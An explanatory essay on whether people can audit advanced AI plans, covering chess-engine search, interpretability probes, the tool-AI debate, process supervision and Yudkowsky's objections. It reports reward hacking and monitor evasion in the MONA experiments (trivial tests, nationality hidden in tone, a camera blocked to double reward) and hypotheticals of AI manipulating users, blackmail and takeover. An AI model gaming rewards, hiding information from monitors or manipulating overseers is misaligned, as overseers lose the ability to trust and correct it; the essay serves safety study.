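# Can people audit the plans of advanced AI systems?

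## What it means to audit a plan

Auditing an AI system's plan means checking it before anyone carries it out. A person examines the plan, or the reasons for it, and decides whether it will do what its users want without causing harm. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have not settled whether people can do this for very capable systems. Several proposals for controlling such systems depend on this kind of human check. One is "tool AI", in which software displays its best plan and leaves it to people to act.

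A route planner's directions are easier to check than a chess engine's moves. A driver who doubts the next turn can zoom out on her phone, see that the route ends at the right address, and compare it with the road she usually takes. She needs to be able to read a map, but she doesn't need any skill at finding short routes. A chess player who doubts the engine's next move knows exactly what the move is but may have no idea whether it is good. The engine can print its main line, which is the best play it has found for both sides, but the opponent is free to play something else, and the reason for a quiet bishop retreat may lie in a position fifteen moves later, in a line the engine did not print.

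### Plans, strategies and consequences

Part of the difference is that the driver can see a whole plan and the chess player cannot. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions proposed to reach a goal, such as a list of turns. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation that may arise, including every reply by an opponent. Winning at chess takes a strategy, and strategies get large quickly. If the opponent has thirty legal replies at each turn, a strategy that covers only the opponent's next three turns must contain 27,930 answers (30 + 900 + 27,000). The engine's main line is only one path through these possibilities, so a player who approves it has approved very little of what the engine might do.

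Both programs find their answers by *search*. They generate many candidate actions or sequences, score them, and keep the best. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, similarly describes automated planning as computing sequences of actions towards a goal, typically through a search that uses rough estimates to decide where to look. A search doesn't produce an argument for its result. The program picks the result because it scored higher than the other candidates, most of which the user never sees.

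An *audit* examines a plan, or the reasons for it, before anyone acts on it. A *test* involves running a solution and observing the result, which doesn't require understanding why the solution works. DeepMind, an AI laboratory, tested its game-playing program AlphaZero in 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). That is good evidence that the program plays well, but it doesn't show whether a particular move in a particular position is a blunder. This kind of testing suits cases where failure does little harm and people can start again, as in chess.

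To audit a plan, a person has to read its steps and also predict what each one will bring about, which requires accurate knowledge of the world at the points where the plan could fail. Philip Paxson, a salesman from North Carolina, drowned in September 2022 after his car went off a collapsed bridge. His family sued Google, alleging that he was following directions from Google Maps and that the company had been told of the collapse but had not updated its navigation system (Schoenbaum, 2023). If this account is right, the route was easy to read but deadly because the map showed a bridge that no longer existed. A neighbour who knew about the collapse could have rejected the route immediately, even without being able to plan one. For this reason, *Machine Reasoning Explainability* includes the planner's model of the problem, and the mismatch between that model and the user's, among the things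 that an explanation of a plan has to address.

In chess, the rules determine exactly which position follows from each move, so a player and an engine cannot disagree about that. They differ in how far they can follow the consequences and how well they can judge the position at the end. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats this gap as a problem of its own, in which users have considerably less computational ability than a planner and an explanation is supposed to reconcile the two. So an auditor can fall short by lacking a fact or by being unable to work out what the known facts imply, and local knowledge fixes only the first problem.

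Long plans are harder to work through even when there is no opponent. *Explainable Planning* (2017) observes that in a long enough plan, a reader may not see which later action a given step supports. It can be enough to say that step A is in the plan because it makes step B possible. For a user who has to approve or reject the whole plan, *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) proposes letting the user swap in a different action, having the planner complete the altered plan, and comparing the two, as drivers do when they drag a route onto another road. It argues that such a user does not need the planning algorithm retold in words, and that the scores the planner gave to intermediate states are not very helpful either. The comparison is only as good as the measure behind it, though. If the planner ranks both plans by travel time and ignores the state of the bridge,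 it can again prefer the route over the collapsed bridge.

### How an AlphaZero-type program chooses a move

Chess programs come up often in the debate about auditing because they play better than any human, humans understand chess fairly well, and the programs' workings are public. An AlphaZero-type program has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move, which indicates which moves to examine, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), which estimates who is winning.

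*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started from random play, with no chess knowledge except the rules, and played 44 million games against itself. Training repeatedly adjusted the network's weights to bring its value for each position closer to the actual result of the game, and its move probabilities closer to the moves that the tree search had favoured.

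The tree search then uses the network's outputs. The tree starts from the current position, the root. Each branch is a legal move, and each node is the position that the move leads to. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine with the same design. According to its *Alphazero Primer*, the program stores two numbers for each node, the number of visits so far (N) and the average value of everything found beneath it (Q). For each branch, it stores the probability (P) that the network gave to the move. The program repeats the following loop 800 times per move during AlphaZero's training and far more often in serious play.

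1. Starting at the root, it follows one branch after another, for both sides, until it arrives at a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position and supplies probabilities for the moves available there. If the game is over, the rules supply the result.
3. The program carries the value back up the path to the root, adding one visit to each node on the way and updating each average.

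At every fork in step 1, the program takes the branch with the highest total of Q + c × P × √N(parent) / (1 + N), where c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The formula favours moves that have done well so far, and adds a bonus for moves that the network rated as likely but the search has hardly examined. Suppose the root has had 100 visits and c is 1.5. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.20, for a total of about 0.32. Move B has a probability of only 0.1, four visits and an average of 0.10, for a total of 0.40. The next visit goes to B, although A has the higher average so far. B will get more visits if its continuations turn out well, but if they turn out badly, its average will drop and the search will return to A.

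When the search stops, the program plays the root move with the most visits. A high average from four visits would be unreliable, since any of the few network estimates behind it may be wrong. Silver and colleagues point out that such errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree.

### What is there to read afterwards

To examine the chosen move, a person can look at the move with its main line, at the tree, or at the network.

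The tree is a real record of AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, so every node is a legal position that a chess player can set up on a board, and every number beside it has a definite meaning. But the tree is too large to check easily. By Silver and colleagues' final figures, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, or 3.6 million a minute. Checking each of those for one second, without a break, would take a person about six weeks.

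A readable record does not necessarily explain a decision. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) notes that visit counts and average values do not directly show why the program chose one action or rejected another. ("Monte Carlo tree search" is the general name for the method above.) This problem has produced a research field, which *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) calls Explainable Search. Lu and colleagues gave a language model recorded trees from a toy problem, a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, and asked it 21 questions about them. Fifteen of the answers contained all the evidence the researchers looked for. The sample answer they print gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next, and it omits one of the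 available moves. The researchers call these results preliminary and have not yet run a study with users, but the sample suggests that even a fluent account of a search tree needs to be checked against the tree.

A deeper limit is that every unfinished line in the tree ends in a number from the network, such as +0.4, which the tree does not explain. The reasons for that number, if "reasons" is the right word, lie in the network's weights, which are not a record of anything in particular. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela Chess Zero network with 109 million weights in 15 layers, and nobody can point to the one that encodes a preference for knights in the centre.

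A chess program can also play well without a search tree. Leela Chess Zero has a setting in which it evaluates a single position and plays the move its network rates most probable. Jenner and colleagues estimate that their network, used without a tree, has a Lichess rating above 2600, which is very strong for a human player. An auditor of that program gets a move, a list of probabilities and the network's weights.

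Even a program that builds a search tree may build one that people cannot read. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor at DeepMind, matched AlphaZero's level in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It learned its own model of how the game develops. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the key difference between the programs is that AlphaZero searches through true game states, while MuZero searches through learned hidden ones. Each node in MuZero's tree is a list of numbers that, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". Training shaped these numbers to predict good moves, values and rewards, but did not require them to correspond to a board. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes a decoder network trained to help interpret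 them in two board games and three Atari games. People can inspect the decoder's output, but it is an indirect view of the numbers and includes the decoder's own errors.

### Search that no programmer wrote

In all these programs, engineers wrote the search procedure, so they know where it is and when it runs. Training might also produce *learned search*, a search-like procedure inside a neural network that no programmer wrote. The idea owes much to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper pointed out that a network could come to run its own planning algorithm, predicting the outcomes of possible plans and picking those that score well on some internal objective. That objective may differ from the one the programmers trained for.

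Learned search would leave no record of a search tree on disk for an auditor to read, and good results would not reveal it either. Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system searches is a fact about its internal structure, not its behaviour; a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything. MuZero played Atari games well even when its makers cut the search to a single simulation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues took this to suggest that the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". A network could do that by searching internally, but it could equally have stored good habits from millions of searched positions, in which case there would be no hidden plan to find. An auditor would have to examine the network's internals to tell which it was doing.

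Researchers who look inside a network find its *internal activity*, the numbers that each layer computes while the network processes an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, this activity differs at every position. It is the closest thing a network has to a record of what it did on a given occasion, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from this activity, such as whether a king is in check. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced a simple and popular version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if a probe is accurate, the information is present in the activity. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) notes that probes reveal correlations, not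 causes, so an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information.

An *intervention* tests for causes by changing the network's activity and watching the output. In activation patching, the common form, researchers run the network on one input and overwrite part of its activity with values saved from a run on another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Jenner and colleagues did this with chess puzzles and slightly altered copies of them, one square and one layer at a time. Where the swap sharply lowered the network's preference for the right move, the overwritten activity must have held information the network needed.

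With these two tools, they found signs of *look-ahead*, which means using information about future moves to choose the present one. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned habits can override look-ahead. Look-ahead is weaker than search, since a network could use information about one future line without comparing it with others.

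## The case that people can review a displayed plan

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute expected very capable AI systems to act on the world by themselves, so it wanted to work out in advance which goals would be safe to give them. Karnofsky argued to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute, that developers could avoid much of the danger by building software that only reports (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). If a computer could calculate what each possible action would lead to, he reasoned, it could print the answer without acting on it.

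Karnofsky imagined a system that would work like Google Maps, which displays a route, lets the user change her request if she dislikes the route, and doesn't drive the car. The system would do the same for any goal, including a user's wish to become powerful.

### A program that ends in a report

Three days after making this comparison, Karnofsky sent Tallinn a program of a few lines to show what he meant. It works as follows.

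1. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, or utility function, which gives a number to any outcome. Karnofsky assumes that it understands the request about as well as a person would.
2. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions. For each one, a prediction function forecasts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. The scoring rule rates that outcome, and the program keeps the action if it beats the best one so far.
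4. After the last action, the program reports the winner. The display breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

The program recommends an action but doesn't carry it out. Suppose a mayor asks how to reduce deaths from flooding, and the program recommends clearing a riverside district. The display shows that 9,000 families would lose their homes. The mayor can reject the plan, add a limit on evictions and run the program again. She can see that the scoring rule left out something she cares about, even if she doesn't know how to forecast floods.

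The mayor is in a weaker position if the forecast is wrong. Karnofsky said that only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing computers and people, but the same function supplies the figures in the display. If it overestimates how many lives the clearance would save, she will read the same overestimate in the report. The display helps her check the goal, but she needs some other source of knowledge to check the forecast.

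A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky called this kind of program a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both calculate which action would score highest. The agent then executes it, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky pointed out that nearly all existing software keeps the calculation separate from the execution, so programmers can leave the execution out.

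He also argued that nothing would lead a tool to deceive its user. The program looks for the action with the highest score and then describes it, and its instructions don't reward descriptions that win approval. It might misinterpret a question and put the wrong plan first, but that would be an ordinary error, which a user has some chance of noticing.

Karnofsky's case for tools did not require perfect review, because he was comparing them with the Institute's plan to launch an autonomous system with carefully chosen goals. He put the chance that this plan would end in disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for the system's safety. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a tool lets people find some of the mistakes before anyone acts.

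### Side effects and the master program

Tallinn first worried that, before displaying anything, a powerful system might take over computers to work on a hard question or act on the world to test its answer. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that computers routinely evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in anything. Tallinn called the prediction function "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. He had already asked Karnofsky to assume a system better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, and nearly all of that ability had to be in this one function.

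The size of the search makes his worry more concrete. A plan with twenty steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. A usable program must therefore choose which plans to examine, as AlphaZero does with moves, and a very capable one might also choose how to obtain and use computing power. The final line of Karnofsky's program is harmless, but it doesn't limit what the program does before reaching that line. Karnofsky's design does limit this by holding the data and hardware fixed. In the 2012 essay he added that a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it, and that people could gradually stop reviewing particular kinds of requests once experience had shown they were safe.

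Tallinn's other objection was that an adviser is easy to turn into an actor. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the adviser for the best action and carries out each answer. In his example, the query is which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a conversion would probably work. He already thought the adviser would be extremely dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, and called it safe only with a well-meaning user who let others check him.

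Karnofsky and Tallinn both accepted that the owner could remove the review step, but they disagreed about whether owners would. Karnofsky expected people to connect software to the world only when they were very confident that it was safe. Tallinn expected competing groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for humans. At the end of June, Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, to a future in which the first such AI was an adviser, its calculations had no side effects, and nobody used it to create another kind of AI. He counted "manipulative answers" as a side effect. Karnofsky objected that any prediction can be made to look unlikely by rephrasing it as a long list of conditions.

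### Can the user trust the summary?

The emails mostly concern whether the system would remain an adviser, and say little about whether its user could judge the advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong both published replies to Karnofsky's essay, and Armstrong's concentrated on the summary of the plan. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he argued that an effective plan would tell people to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician, rather than consist of a line such as "cure all diseases". The user would have to rely on the program's summary of what these steps would do together, and somebody would have to define what makes a summary good. People couldn't define this just by picking the summaries they liked, since they wouldn't know what the underlying plans would do.

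Armstrong also feared that the program would favour plans that seduce the reader. That depends on what the score measures. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 if carried out but has only a 10% chance of being accepted, while plan B would be worth 60 and has a 95% chance. A program that scores the result of carrying out each plan will report A, but one that scores the result of *displaying* each plan will report B, which has an expected value of 57 against 10 for A. For the second program, any wording that makes people more likely to accept a plan also raises its score, even if the wording is misleading. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread on the essay, noticed that Karnofsky's prediction function doesn't specify which of these results to score. Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to deceive works only for the first kind of program.

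Armstrong found one advantage in human review. If people were following instructions to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, they would become suspicious and stop, even if the plan's summary had disguised its purpose. But a program that takes this into account will search for plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that if a plan may use everything its owner has, the most effective plan is likely to use the AI itself, perhaps by giving it control. A reviewer can refuse such a plan if the summary states it plainly.

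One of Armstrong's readers replied that Armstrong was assuming an opaque system, while Karnofsky seemed to have a transparent one in mind. This is a fair defence of the original proposal, but it requires a transparency that AlphaZero-type programs lack, since their search trees don't explain the values the network assigns to positions.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Even if people can review plans, they may not be willing to wait. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. If human review takes half the time of each decision, making the AI infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the whole process, so removing the person becomes more profitable as the AI improves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, claims that AI companies are already trying to build agents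 because their customers want them.

Gwern also doubts that the reviewers would remain useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, they mainly picked from the engine's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. The essay also argues that systems able to act will become more intelligent, since they can choose what to learn from and try out their ideas.

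The usual reply to the objection that review is too slow is to require approval only where the stakes are high. A week spent reviewing a ten-year vaccination programme lengthens it by about 0.2%, while a one-second pause can ruin a high-frequency trade. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. A legal requirement for approval seems realistic for plans where delay does little harm and failure would be terrible. It answers the objection about speed better than the objection that reviewers lack the skill, because an official could comply by signing off on a plan she doesn't understand.

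### Rewarding steps that people approve of

Karnofsky's separation between calculating and reporting is easy to make in a program people write by hand. When a neural network produces both the plan and the explanation, training shapes them together, and the result depends heavily on what the training rewards. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. If the reward depends only on final results, the system may learn to get good results by methods nobody would have approved.

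In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought proposed supervising the steps an AI system takes rather than its results. Ought was developing an AI research assistant and was largely interested in questions whose answers arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a vaccine over thirty years. The essay compares a business adviser trained on returns, which learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, with one trained to imitate decisions that a human supervisor judges good in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. Engineers had to judge the James Webb Space Telescope in advance too, and they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

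For this to work, designers must break a long task into short ones that make sense separately. Ought admitted that training a whole system on final results nearly always improves whatever measure people track, and that the parts soon lose their separate meanings. But it expected people to switch to supervising process for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Karnofsky later took up the idea and credited it mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano. Some evidence for it comes from mathematics. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI reported that a model that learned to grade solutions from feedback on individual steps was much more reliable than one that learned from final answers. OpenAI did not know how far this result would apply to other subjects.

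### MONA

Grading each step does not solve the problem if training then adds up the grades over the whole task. The system can learn an early step that looks fine and also sets up an undeserved reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

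where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", replaces this sum with

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

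Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two rules in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the model's code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the trivial ones. With γ set to 1, ordinary training gives the trivial tests a total reward of 1.9 and the thorough ones 1.5, so the model has a reason to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so the model has no reason to make them easy. In the actual experiment, ordinary training produced high measured rewards, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced better code despite lower measured rewards.

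In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to hide the information in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change did not sharply reduce its performance.

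The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera's view with a box and collect the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval signal less accurate, the agent had to consider more future steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a number of steps that gave good performance without the cheating.

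These results support MONA's training rule more than they support human review. No person had to judge an unfamiliar plan in any of the three settings. Other language models supplied the grades in the first two, and the researchers computed the approval in the third from the behaviour they wanted. The monitor in the loan experiment also mattered less than it might seem. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the model trained in the ordinary way still hid them, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject.

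Another experiment shows why the overseer has to judge in advance. Farquhar and colleagues gave each rewritten loan application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the result as the approval. The system again learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, although it was still optimising only one step. Asking better forecasters can fail similarly. Traders in a prediction market set up by the overseer may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without ever mentioning the signal.

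With MONA, the overseer must also judge each individual step. A model can still write code that hard-codes the expected test answers, or convince a rater that a bad action will turn out well. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues assume that evaluating a plan is easier than producing one, and they say that a system trained with MONA could still learn a multi-step hack by accident.

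The method's drawback is that the system won't learn good plans if the overseer can't see why they are good. Farquhar and colleagues expect that AlphaGo's move 37, a Go move that experts first thought was a blunder, would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. A MONA system can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action accurately reflects how well an expert would do from there, the system will perform at least as well as the expert, and it may do better by choosing more carefully at every step. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and correct most cheating before it caused a catastrophe.

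They expect this to change as AI plans become too hard for people to anticipate. MONA would then restrict the system to plans that people can follow. Suppose a system for planning cancer treatment could discover a sequence of drugs that no doctor would have tried. If the doctors who rate its steps see no reason to give the first drug, the system won't learn the sequence, whether it would have cured the patients or killed them.

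## The case that plans beyond human ability cannot be checked

MONA gives up plans that an overseer cannot see the point of. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks these include nearly all the plans for which people would need a very capable system. He made an early version of this argument in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. He left open the possibility that a system that only displays plans would turn out to be the best design, but complained that Karnofsky had described its hardest parts in English without saying how they would work. One of these parts was the last line of Karnofsky's program, which reports the winning action in a form the user can understand.

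### True answers that don't help

Yudkowsky's first example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Suppose Deep Blue advises a player that she will lose unless she moves a pawn, and she asks why. The true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position that the program has scored with a formula. She can't read the tree, and any answer short enough to read leaves out nearly all of it.

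In Yudkowsky's second example, a system claims that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The cure depends on the protein folding into the right shape, which he wrote that people could not verify. A chemist can read the whole sequence without learning the shape. The example is slightly weaker now, because she could compare the claim with a prediction from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program. She could also make the protein and measure it, though that would be a test rather than an audit. Confirming the shape still wouldn't show that the protein cures cancer.

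### The patient who is told he will die

The obvious remedy is to make the program prefer plans that its user can understand, which requires a way to score understanding. In Yudkowsky's rough version, the program models the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the facts after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation on that basis. The program then searches for ways to change the user's mind as well as ways to solve his problem.

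Yudkowsky simplified an example of what could go wrong from a commenter on Karnofsky's essay. In it, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program reports that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will believe the report and kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

If the best real treatment costs $20,000 and works nine times out of ten, the fatal report beats it on both price and success rate. The report is also easy to understand and turns out to be accurate, since the patient does die soon. The program can produce such a report without any wish to harm him, as long as its score counts what happens after he reads the report and leaves out his wish to stay alive.

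Changing the score creates other problems. If the program ignores accuracy and scores only how good the outcome is, it may lie to the patient so that he does what it rates as best. If it scores his happiness, it may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain. A program that scores only the result of carrying out each treatment would not consider the patient's reaction. A second doctor might also have contradicted the forecast. But a rule that rewarded clear and accurate reports would not have protected this patient.

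### Why better plans may be harder to check

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He chooses his points to answer particular doubts, so he has asked people not to call any one of them his main argument. Several related points on the list concern human review.

1. The system is better than people at the task. It searches options that they don't, and they can't work out all the consequences of its answer.
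2. The answer takes effect in the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand.
3. A sufficiently powerful plan relies on something that the system has worked out and people have not. At the least, the system knows that this sequence of actions leads to the desired result.
4. If people could foresee all the effects of its plans, the system would be weaker than they are in that area, and they could nearly have made the plans themselves.
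5. So people can't tell by inspecting a powerful plan whether its consequences will be good.

When Yudkowsky talks about a powerful plan, he means a plan for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is using tiny self-copying machines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He says he doesn't recommend this and uses it to show the scale of what is needed. In a written discussion in 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky considered what instructions for building such machines would look like. Yudkowsky described megabytes of commands to small manipulators, repeated until trillions of atoms were in place, and said that no human could check what all the commands were for.

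The 2022 list also illustrates the third step with an example. People in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they didn't know. Yudkowsky warned that an AI could likewise use undiscovered facts about human minds to manipulate its operators.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* moves the example to the eleventh century. A householder would see the point of cooling his rooms with river water, but he would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution without seeing the machine run or hearing it explained. If he switched it on, he would feel cold air within minutes, although he wouldn't learn whether the fluid in the pipes was poisonous. An honest builder could also divide the explanation into facts that he can check. He already knows that a wet cloth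 cools his skin as it dries. He could then learn that a liquid evaporating inside the pipes cools the room, and that a pump squeezes the vapour so that it gives off its heat outside. This would take much longer than looking at a drawing, but he could then check part of the design.

### The exception for machine-checked proofs

In a 2021 debate, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher more optimistic than Yudkowsky, pressed him on which tasks an AI could do safely. Yudkowsky granted one exception, a hypothetical case in which people could save the world with a machine-readable proof of a single theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A fairly "shallow" system might then be enough. It would learn a vast number of proof patterns by practising against itself, and search through them without understanding mathematics as deeply as people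 do. Yudkowsky thought this plausible but not certain, and said that if such a task existed, he would want research to turn to it immediately.

People can rely on a formal proof without understanding it, because a small, trusted program checks each step. This works even if the proof is enormous or the system that wrote it is dishonest. AI systems now write such proofs. People still have to read the theorem to make sure it states what they wanted to prove, but the theorem is usually far shorter than the proof.

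Ngo hoped that the exception might extend to science. Yudkowsky gave him three reasons why science is different.

- People have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.
- A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, so a system that does science has to model that world.
- Science often requires experiments. To design one, the system must search for a set-up whose result will distinguish between hypotheses, and this is already a kind of planning.

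Only the first reason is about checking. The other two are about abilities the system needs and could also use against people. Yudkowsky accepted that this danger comes in degrees. He thought a system that only analysed observations it had no part in producing would be more dangerous than one that did mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one that ran experiments.

### When people carry out the plan

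Ngo also proposed a system much like Karnofsky's tool, which would leave people to carry out its plans. Yudkowsky asked how this would make the system safer. He argued that if the system designs a tiny machine, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person reads them and retypes them into an email. The person can't tell what the sequences do, so her involvement adds no protection.

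Ngo suggested a system that gives only a brief, high-level description of a plan, which would be easier to read. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is safe, but its output is useless to Ngo. Yudkowsky thinks the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find a plan that would succeed, and it must still do that work even if it outputs only a short description.

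In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon tries to explain this point through a partly fictional conversation with John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth asks the reader to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any goal, and most ways of acquiring them conflict with things people value. This would be true even if no AI ever acted on the list. Finding a plan that works and is also acceptable is hard, even when people carry it out.

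Raemon argues that inspecting plans and rejecting the bad ones may not be enough, because a researcher may not recognise the bad ones and may have to read a great many plans before she reaches a good one. Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good plan and catches 99% of the bad ones. If half the plans she receives are good, about 99% of those she accepts will be good. If only one in 10,000 is good, she will accept about a hundred bad plans for every good one.

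Nobody knows the real proportion, and a useful search for plans isn't random. Developers could train the system to offer only plans that look reasonable, but Raemon isn't sure this would help, since some of those plans might have hidden harms.

In the comments on the dialogue, Ngo replaced curing cancer in the argument with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form but clearly fails for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters without harming anyone. He suspected that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. If it works for curing cancer, cancer must differ from chess in some relevant way, and Ngo objected that the dialogue doesn't identify the difference.

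Other commenters suggested that the difference is what the program is allowed to do. A chess program can only choose among legal moves. One commenter imagined a system that could use any means to win, and that told the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knew about an affair, and would lose on purpose. A reviewer who hadn't heard of the affair would see only a polite question and approve it. Limiting the system to chess moves prevents the blackmail without anyone having to notice it. Designers can sometimes set similar limits in other fields. A medical program that can only propose molecules can't recommend blackmail, although the molecules could still be poisonous.

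Another commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* pointed out that many plans are too large to write down in advance. In biological research, each experiment depends on the results of the last, so a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result. The system might instead propose a strategy of keeping an AI running to read the results and choose each next step. A person who approves this strategy is deciding whether to trust that AI. The commenter allowed that a cure for cancer might not require this, since a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

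### Can people check any useful plans?

Yudkowsky claims that people cannot check any plan for a pivotal act and then safely use it. He doesn't claim this about every useful plan, and his argument wouldn't support it. People may be able to tell that a plan will work once they see it, even if they couldn't have known beforehand. The Rubik's Cube in his 2012 reply is a good example. He says researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Yet a child given a 20-move solution can check it by turning the cube.

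The cube is an easy case because its rules are simple and a wrong move does no harm. Real plans often lack these advantages. Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how often checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

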